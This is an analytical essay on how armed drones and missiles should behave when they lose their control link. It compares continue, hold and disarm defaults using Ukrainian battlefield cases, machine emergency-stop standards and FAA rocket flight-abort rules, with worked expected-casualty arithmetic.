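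A rule for drones could still take the same form as the mine rule, which combines a deadline, a maximum failure rate and an independent backup. That form is much more precise than the Geneva clause on deactivation. The deadline would have to be in minutes, because a drone, unlike a mine, searches for targets. The maximum failure rate might also have to be lower, because an army that launched a million drones a year could meet a limit of one in 1,000 and still leave 1,000 live ones behind.

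### Why links fail in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine constantly lose contact with their drones. Jammers near the front, sometimes operated by the drone's own side, drown out the control signal or the video. The British think tank RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which operators steer through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Jamming did not cause all of those failures.

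Terrain can cut the link even if no enemy interferes. Over perfectly flat ground, an antenna 10 metres high can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away, but only from about 17 kilometres once the drone is a metre above the ground. Trees and buildings shorten the range further. An attacking drone therefore tends to lose contact in its last seconds, when its operator has the best view of the target.

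Commercial networks can also fail or be restricted by their owners. On July 24, 2025, the Starlink satellite service, which many Ukrainian units rely on, went down for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it had failed along the whole front. In February 2026, Starlink's owner, SpaceX, blocked unregistered terminals in Ukraine after Russia had mounted some on attack drones.

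Both sides have looked for ways to keep attacking without a dependable radio link. One is automatic terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on the target its operator chose. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a small module that does this for roughly the last 500 metres. A March 2025 CSIS study reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures may be optimistic because they came largely from people involved in the programmes, but they explain why armies want the technology.

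A drone can also be controlled through a thin glass fibre that it unspools as it flies, carrying commands and video that radio jammers can't block. Russia used such drones heavily in the fighting for its Kursk region in early 2025, and both sides now fly them in large numbers. Common ranges are 10 to 20 kilometres, although some spools are longer. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. For override, though, fibre has a great advantage over the other countermeasures to jamming, because the operator can see the target and turn the drone away until the end of the flight. Armies that say jamming leaves them no alternative to autonomy should have to explain why a fibre wouldn't work, at least at short range.

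By contrast, Russia's V2U drone, which probably selects its own targets, depends least on contact with an operator. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, it carries a commercial Nvidia processor and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. If it works as described, jamming the operator's signal would hardly affect it, but a Russian commander who changed his mind would also have little way to stop it.

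### Finishing an attack or starting another

A drone with terminal guidance and the V2U both keep attacking after they lose contact, but they leave very different decisions to the machine. Suppose an operator uses terminal guidance to lock a drone onto a truck 500 metres away, and the link then fails. At 25 metres a second, the drone arrives in 20 seconds. Someone could still walk into its path, but a person chose that truck, using information that is only 20 seconds old when the drone arrives.

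If smoke hides the truck and the drone starts looking for another one, nobody has chosen what it will hit. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. Under the current definitions, a weapon that selected and engaged such targets would count as autonomous and would generally need senior review.

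The line is harder to apply when the weapon loses sight of its target. A truck that comes out from behind a tree after two seconds is almost certainly the same truck, but one that comes out of a village after a minute may not be. The software should limit how long it can lose track of the target before the operator's choice lapses, and the limit should be shorter where there are many similar vehicles. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, was an intermediate case, because the operators had chosen groups of targets and the drones could prioritise within them. Allowing this was defensible at a military airfield full of bombers, but it would be much more dangerous in a car park.

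The age of the operator's decision also matters. Suppose an operator picks a radar from a picture and sends a drone on a 40-minute flight, but the link is lost in the second minute. The operator has chosen a target, but a school bus could park beside it in the remaining 38 minutes. The operator's earlier choice is a good reason to continue for 20 seconds but a poor one to continue for half an hour, unless the target is something like a bunker in an empty training area.

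### Continue, hold or become harmless

A weapon that loses contact can continue, hold or become harmless. The table divides the first option into attacking a target the weapon already had and attacking a new one.

| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue against the chosen target | Low | Grows with the time since a person last saw the target | Hide the target until the weapon loses track of it |
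| Continue and select new targets | Lowest | High wherever civilians might be present | Put out decoys, or park beside civilian vehicles |
| Hold, for example by circling | Uses fuel and may ruin the timing of an attack | Low at first, but the weapon must eventually come down | Jam until the fuel runs out, or shoot it down |
| Become harmless | Loses the attack and often the weapon | Lowest, if the mechanism works | Jam |

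How much a lost-contact rule weakens an attack depends on how often the link fails and when. Suppose an army sends 100 drones against trucks, and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them, 40 after the operator has locked onto a truck and 30 before. If every drone becomes harmless on losing contact, only 30 attacks go ahead. If drones may finish attacks on targets the operator has already chosen, 70 do. Letting the 30 drones without a target search for their own brings the total to 100, but if one in ten of those picks a civilian vehicle, the army makes three wrongful strikes that no operator could have prevented. In this example, letting drones finish chosen attacks saves 40 of the 70 that jamming would otherwise stop, without any drone picking its own target.

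Holding works best for a drone that hasn't started its attack. It can climb, which often restores the link, and wait for instructions. A self-driving car does something similar when it stops because its driver doesn't respond. But a drone can't stay in the air indefinitely, so it needs a second default for when its fuel runs low.

A weapon that can land can hold by flying home, but the civil rule for this needs changing in war. Civil drones that lose contact should go where everyone expects, because that makes airliner crews safer. An enemy who knows a military drone's route can wait along it or follow the drone back to its operators. Only friendly air defences and the commander who approves the flight should be able to predict the route.

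Whichever default an army picks, the weapon has to recognise that it has lost contact. ICAO's definitions separate a brief interruption from a lost link by a maximum time, and a weapon could do the same by listening for a short signal from its operator every second. If the weapon misses 10 per cent of these signals at random, and treats five misses in a row as a lost link, the chance of a false alarm in an hour is about 3 per cent:

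3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.03

Waiting for seven misses reduces this to about 0.03 per cent, though it adds two seconds without control. The delay hardly matters for a drone that circles for hours, but it is a tenth of a 20-second dive. Real interference comes in bursts, so designers would have to set the number of misses from trials near working jammers.

### A stop button for the enemy

Commanders' strongest objection to a harmless default is that it gives the enemy a way to stop their weapons. If a weapon disarms when it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link with noise, without the valid code needed to send a false abort command. Encrypting the abort command, however carefully, does not prevent this. Frankel's proposal for nuclear missiles avoided the problem because the missile would have destroyed itself only on receiving a coded signal, and would have flown on if it received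 nothing.

Making a weapon harmless when it loses contact matters less as an incentive to jam if the enemy would jam anyway. In Ukraine, both sides already jam as much as they can, so a harmless default would make their existing jammers more effective but might not lead them to deploy many more. It could give an enemy that jams little a new reason to jam. Jamming is also risky, because a powerful jammer gives away its position and some missiles can home in on it. However, a weapon that switches to the jammer without permission has selected a new target.

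The opposite danger is that an enemy sends commands the weapon accepts. In 2009 American forces learned that Iraqi insurgents had used software costing about $26 to record unencrypted video from Predator drones, though the insurgents could not control the aircraft. In 2012 researchers from the University of Texas drew a small helicopter drone off course in New Mexico by imitating the satellite signals it used to navigate, without touching its command link. Ukraine has sent Russian Shahed attack drones off course in the same way. A weapon that returns home, or disarms over a supposedly empty field, may therefore not be where its navigation system places it.

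Civil aviation has security requirements to prevent the hijacking of command links. ICAO's requirements cover authentication, integrity and protection against replay, according to a document from the ITU, the United Nations agency that manages radio frequencies. Authentication proves that a command comes from an authorised station, and integrity checks reveal whether anyone has altered it. Protection against replay stops an enemy from recording a genuine command, such as "abort", and reusing it later. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji also requires operators to authenticate a backup link or a new control station before it takes over, because a hurried crew might otherwise skip the check.

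Weapons need all of this and one more precaution, because an enemy will recover some of them and take them apart. If every drone in a batch shares a key, taking one apart may compromise the rest. Giving each drone its own key, which expires when the mission ends, limits the loss to that drone. It also helps if a drone in flight refuses orders to attack outside its original limits, because an enemy who takes over the link can then waste the drone but can't easily turn it on the people who launched it.

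### A different default for each phase

A weapon's default is easier to choose if it depends on what the weapon was doing when contact failed, since no single default suits every weapon. An interceptor already flying at an incoming missile should continue, because it has seconds left and a ship may depend on it. A drone diving at a truck its operator has just chosen should usually finish the dive, and disarm if it misses, as a torpedo must.

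A drone that loses contact while still searching for a target should hold for a few minutes and try its backup links. If nobody answers, it should fly to a place the commander has picked and land or disarm there. The second safeguard is a battery that runs out. If an army finds this too great a disadvantage in a heavily jammed area, it can control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, send it only against targets that people have already chosen, or let it search for only a few minutes in a small area with no civilians. The last option in effect means doing without an override, and the commander should have to approve the search on that basis before launch.

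Underwater vehicles need a different scheme because they are out of contact for most of a normal mission. They could come up at agreed times to receive orders, and their permission to attack would lapse if they missed a scheduled contact. An enemy could exploit this by jamming near the surface, but would first have to know when and where the vehicle was due to come up.

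## Does stopping a weapon in flight make anyone safer?

A drone can land or disarm at a place chosen by its commander, but only if it can get there. This problem rarely arises in a factory, because most machines stop being dangerous once they stop moving.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In category 0, the controls cut the power at once, and the machine coasts to a halt unless a mechanical brake stops it. In category 1, the motors stay powered to bring the machine to a stop, and the controls then cut the power. In category 2, the machine stops under control but keeps its power, ready to continue.

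ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off. A machine that still has power might start again through a fault or a colleague's mistake while someone has an arm inside it. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, while category 1 stops the machine first, and the choice depends on whether coasting would be dangerous. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time without power, so braking it first is safer.

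Most flying weapons cannot stop in place. If a cruise missile flying level at 50 metres and 245 metres a second lost its engine and wings, it would still travel almost 800 metres before hitting the ground, and with its wings it would glide farther. A category 0 stop would turn a guided missile into an unguided one. A category 1 stop would be a landing followed by a shutdown, which few weapons can do. Circling or hovering resembles a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 rules out for emergencies, but it is often the best stop available for a drone.

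### The officer and the destruct lines

Space launch is the main civil field in which people routinely prepare to destroy a vehicle after it has left the ground. For decades, a flight safety officer made that decision at American ranges. Analysts drew destruct lines on a map between the planned route and populated areas, and during the flight computers calculated the "instantaneous impact point", where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If the point crossed a line, the officer sent the destruct command, and explosive charges split open the fuel tanks or motor casing.

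The charges end the thrust, so the impact point stops moving, and they scatter the propellant so that less of it explodes on the ground. Debris still spreads as it falls, and the officer needed time to react, so the lines had to be well away from the towns they protected.

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, but its two boosters flew on, still burning. The safety officer destroyed them 37 seconds later.

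### When a rocket needs an abort system

Section 450.101(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires launch companies to protect people outside the areas they control from "high consequence events", accidents that could hurt many people at once. A company can comply by using an abort system, showing that any foreseeable failure would do little harm, or convincing the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough.

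The regulation measures harm in conditional expected casualties. This is the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure, assuming that it happens. Section 450.108 then sets the standard for the abort system:

| Conditional expected casualties from the worst foreseeable failure | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or fewer | No abort system for this purpose |
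| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | An abort system that meets the general rules for safety-critical equipment |
| More than 0.01 | A "highly reliable" system, with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence |

An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025) calls the middle tier a "reduced reliability" system. The top tier begins at one casualty per hundred such failures, a strict threshold for an event that may never happen.

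Under a separate limit, which takes the chance of failure into account, expected public casualties must not exceed 0.0001 for the launch as a whole. If a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would cause 0.01 casualties on average, the expected casualties are 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, twice the limit. The conditional measure ignores the 2 per cent, so a company can't escape the abort requirement just by predicting that its rocket will rarely fail. One reason for looking at consequences separately, according to slides from the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), is that society is often less tolerant of one accident with ten casualties than of ten accidents with one each.

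The 0.999 figure applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and to any equipment on the ground. If the abort needs both, and each just meets the standard, the combination works about 998 times in 1,000. Proving 0.999 by trial alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so companies also rely on analysis and component tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required the same figure for both the termination system and the command system.

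These rules, known as Part 450, have governed all American launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). They may soon loosen in places. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that one proposal would let a company switch its abort capability off for one phase of flight and on again for a later one. Another would require companies to calculate conditional expected casualties, which abort limits must keep at or below 0.01 when a rocket leaves its course, as a single average across aborted flights and flights that strayed too far. Some applicants had calculated the two outcomes separately, and others had counted only one.

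Suppose an abort leaves 0.002 expected casualties and works 999 times in 1,000, while a rocket that flew on would cause 5. Weighted by probability, the average is about 0.007, which passes:

0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 0.007

The public can comment until December 9, and a broader licensing overhaul is due in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

### When it is safer to let the rocket fly

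Section 450.108 also requires companies to avoid aborts that would put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue. The FAA's compliance guide, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), calls this common sense and explains how to do it. For each way the rocket might go wrong, analysts compare the expected casualties from aborting with those from continuing. They should also avoid placing a limit where an abort would drop debris on a busy shipping lane or air route if another location would work.

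It can be best to let an off-course rocket keep flying. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 left French Guiana in the wrong direction because of an input error. The rocket was otherwise working normally, and both its satellites eventually reached their intended orbits. The FAA would let such a flight continue if it met the ordinary risk limits on its actual course, and would require an abort before it exceeded them.

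Losing the tracking data is a harder problem, because nobody can then tell whether the rocket is still on course. The FAA handles this with a countdown whose length analysts calculate before the flight. If the data haven't returned when it reaches zero, the system aborts the flight. A rocket that was already outside its limits when the data failed should normally be destroyed at once. But if it was flying normally over a populated area, the abort should wait until the rocket would have passed that area on its normal course.

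Companies usually switch the abort capability off before the rocket reaches orbit, because an accidental explosion there would leave debris circling the earth. Some also switch it off just before a landing. Under the guide, a reduction in conditional expected casualties must be at least twofold to count as material, because analysts can't know exactly where people will be or how a rocket will break up.

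### How computers took over the destruct decision

On February 19, 2017, SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Florida that relied on an onboard computer, rather than an officer on the ground, to destroy it if necessary. The computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that people set before the flight, and fires the destruct charges if the rocket exceeds one. Rocket Lab moved its Electron rocket to such a system in 2019. By 2026 most American orbital launches used one, because SpaceX conducts most of those launches. But NASA's Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022, kept the older system, which relies on a command from the ground.

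One reason for the move was to reduce delay. According to the FAA guide, most hardware delays are under a second, while the officer's delay is usually the largest and is very uncertain. Officers tend to react more slowly when the rocket looked healthy before it failed. Some train to act before the rocket reaches a limit, which can make their delay negative but risks destroying a rocket that would have recovered.

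An onboard system also does not need a radio signal from the ground, which the rocket's exhaust can weaken, or a tracking station, which might lose the rocket below the horizon. Ranges save money on radars, transmitters and staff.

Giving the decision to a computer suits rockets because people can set numerical criteria for it beforehand. The FAA guide warns against relying on a rule that an officer should act if the rocket is "obviously erratic", and keeps that rule only for failures nobody foresaw. A rocket's safety computer needs the rocket's position and speed, but it doesn't have to distinguish a school bus from a missile launcher.

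Even a purely numerical rule can be wrong. In March 2024 the first Kairos rocket, built by the Japanese company Space One, destroyed itself five seconds after lift-off. The rocket was working, but the company later found that it had predicted too much thrust. The rocket therefore climbed more slowly than expected and went outside the permitted limits.

### Forty seconds over the Gulf

Destruct charges can also fire without breaking up the vehicle immediately, as happened on the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship on April 20, 2023. Several engines failed, the rocket lost its steering and began to tumble, and the onboard system fired its explosive charges. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The charges had opened holes in the tanks, but the structure was stronger than the engineers had assumed.

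The debris from the break-up fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but the 40-second delay could have mattered a great deal nearer a coast. The FAA counts the delay in an abort up to the moment it is "finally accomplished", for example when the impact point stops moving, so an abort can be late even if the system fires on time.

SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight. Musk said the strengthening involved a much longer explosive cord to open the tanks. On November 18, 2023, the system destroyed the second Starship's upper stage after its engines shut down early.

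An abort that works as intended can still endanger people. In January 2025 another Starship's safety system triggered after the upper stage failed, and debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands. Airliners diverted or circled to avoid it, and the FAA received a report of minor damage to a vehicle on South Caicos. Under the FAA guide, even one gram of debris can count as hazardous to an aircraft. The agency nevertheless decided in October 2026 to accept more of this risk and dropped a rolling limit on it (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*).

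### What an aborted weapon can do

Launch companies can launch from a coast and close the sea beneath a rocket's path. An army attacking a town cannot choose the location or clear the area beneath a weapon's path in the same way, so what the weapon does after an abort matters more than it does for a rocket.

| Action | Where the weapon or its parts end up | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|
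| Divert | The warhead explodes somewhere else, ideally on empty ground | When the weapon can no longer turn far enough |
| Loiter | In the air and still armed, until the fuel runs low | When the weapon starts a dive it can't leave |
| Climb away | In the air, after passing low over the target | When it is too low to pull out |
| Disarm | The whole weapon hits the ground near its original target, leaving an unexploded warhead | Just before impact, if the fuze can still respond |
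| Self-destruct | Fragments fall below and ahead of the explosion | When the explosion itself would reach the people at risk |

The best-known weapon that can divert in flight is the Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile. According to the US Navy, controllers can use a two-way satellite link to switch it to any of 15 targets stored before launch, or to new coordinates. It can also loiter. The Navy presents retargeting mainly as a way to hit something else, but controllers could presumably abort a strike by sending the missile to coordinates in the sea or an empty desert. Sending it to another target begins a second engagement, and somebody has to check that target as carefully as the first.

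Crews who guide missiles with a laser have a simpler method, which American and British forces call "shift cold". They pick an empty spot near the target before firing. If a civilian appears, they move the laser to that spot and the missile follows it. The warhead still explodes, but on ground the crew has already looked at. This works only while the missile has enough time and speed left to reach the spot.

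The maker of Israel's Harpy drone added an abort option in a later model, the Harop. The Harpy searches for radars without an operator's help and reportedly destroys itself if it finds none. The Harop sends video to an operator, who can break off an attack and return the drone to circling. AeroVironment advertises a similar "wave-off" for its Switchblade drones. But operators of earlier Switchblade 600s gave up control for the final dive, according to Just Security, so they presumably couldn't wave one off during the dive.

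How late a diving munition can climb away depends heavily on its speed. If it pulls out of a vertical dive along a circular path, the height it needs is roughly

height = speed² ÷ acceleration

If a munition can pull out of a dive with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, it needs 125 metres to do so at 50 metres a second and must start 2.5 seconds before impact. At 100 metres a second, it needs 500 metres and must start 5 seconds before impact. These figures are illustrative and leave out the time the command takes to arrive.

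Circling gives people time to think but doesn't make the weapon safe. A few weapons can land afterwards. Rafael, another Israeli company, says soldiers can call off an attack by its small two-rotor drone, the FireFly, and bring it back. This moves some of the danger from the people near the target to the soldiers, who have to collect a drone carrying a warhead.

Interceptors often destroy themselves without any command. The land version of the American Phalanx gun, used in the C-RAM base defence, fires explosive rounds that blow up in the air if they miss. The naval version fires solid metal rounds, which fall into the sea. Even a small failure rate matters on land, because the gun fires 75 rounds a second. If 1 per cent of the 300 rounds in a four-second burst failed to explode, three would come down intact.

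Larger interceptors do more damage when self-destruction fails. On November 15, 2022, an S-300 air-defence missile landed on a farm in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Polish investigators reportedly concluded that Ukraine had fired it at incoming Russian missiles. S-300 missiles normally self-destruct if they miss, but this one apparently didn't.

### Debris now or a dud later

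A weapon disarmed in flight still hits the ground. A Tomahawk weighs about 1.3 tonnes at the start of its cruise. At that weight and 245 metres a second, it would hit with about 39 million joules, the energy in roughly 9 kilograms of TNT, and any remaining fuel could burn. The impact would do far less damage than the missile's warhead of some 450 kilograms, but it could still wreck a house.

Small weapons are dangerous too. The FAA guide suggests treating a piece of falling debris as hazardous from about 15 joules of kinetic energy, and a 12-kilogram munition striking at 50 metres a second has 15,000 joules.

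If a weapon is disarmed in flight, its unexploded warhead remains where it lands. If that is a street, residents have to stay away until a clearance team arrives, which may take months in a war, and a child may find the warhead before then. Self-destruction avoids most of this danger but scatters fragments immediately, and over a crowd the fragments may do more harm than an unexploded warhead.

Disarming therefore seems better when there are people directly below, and self-destruction when the weapon is over empty land. Armies have a reason to prefer self-destruction everywhere, because an enemy can take an intact weapon apart and copy it. Designers who chose self-destruction everywhere for that reason would be putting secrecy ahead of the safety of people below.

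Any method of stopping a weapon in flight needs to be tested for whether it makes the weapon safe, as well as whether it triggers. When Starship's self-destruct charges fired, the rocket stayed in one piece at first. A drone's self-destruct charge might break its wings but leave the warhead able to explode.

### When an abort lowers the harm

Once someone has recognised a mistake, the comparison is between *C*, the expected casualties if the weapon continues, and *A*, the expected casualties if the abort works. If it works with probability *r*, and a failed abort leaves the weapon on its original course, then trying it gives

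*r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × *C*

Trying to abort lowers the expected number of casualties whenever a successful abort would cause fewer casualties than letting the weapon continue, however unreliable the abort is. Suppose a munition is heading for a bus and would cause 12 casualties, while diverting it into the field next to the bus would cause 0.5 on average. An abort that works nine times in ten reduces the expected number from 12 to 1.65, so the operator should clearly try. But a commander who approved the attack because someone could always stop it should have expected 1.65 casualties in such a case, not 0.5.

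A failed attempt to abort a weapon in flight can do more harm than no attempt. A munition that turns halfway and then stops responding may hit a crowd that would otherwise have been safe. Designers can reduce this risk by making the weapon check that it can complete the manoeuvre before starting it.

In a dense town, aborting a strike may do little more than change who gets hurt. If an operator expects 4 casualties on one street from continuing and 3 on the next from diverting, the difference is probably smaller than the error in either estimate. The FAA's factor of two would be a reasonable test here too. An operator who can't at least halve the expected harm has little reason to divert the weapon to the second street, whose residents had nothing to do with the target.

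With interceptors, the harm can move to the people the weapon was defending. Imagine a ship with one chance to stop an incoming object that would kill 50 sailors if it were a missile. The crew has fired and now suspects that the object is a friendly fighter with two people on board. Leaving aside debris, and assuming that the interceptor would hit, aborting lowers the expected deaths only if the probability *q* that the object is a missile satisfies

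50 × *q* < 2 × (1 − *q*)

That is true only if *q* is below about 4 per cent. If the object might be an airliner with 200 people on board, aborting is the better choice by the same calculation unless the crew is more than 80 per cent sure it is a missile. A ship with a second layer of defence can abort more readily in both cases.

For attacks on the ground, where a weapon is when it receives the abort often matters more than how it aborts. An abort may still save the people at the target long after it is too late to abort harmlessly. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second has to cross two kilometres of housing to reach its target. During those 40 seconds, an abort will drop the drone or its debris on the houses unless the drone can fly clear of them.

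Rocket engineers check the vehicle before it reaches land, so that if its measurements are outside the expected range, the abort happens over the sea. A drone could have a similar checkpoint at the edge of a town, where the operator confirms the target from a fresh picture while the drone is still over an empty field. An abort after that point might still save lives, but the operator would be choosing which part of the town to put at risk.
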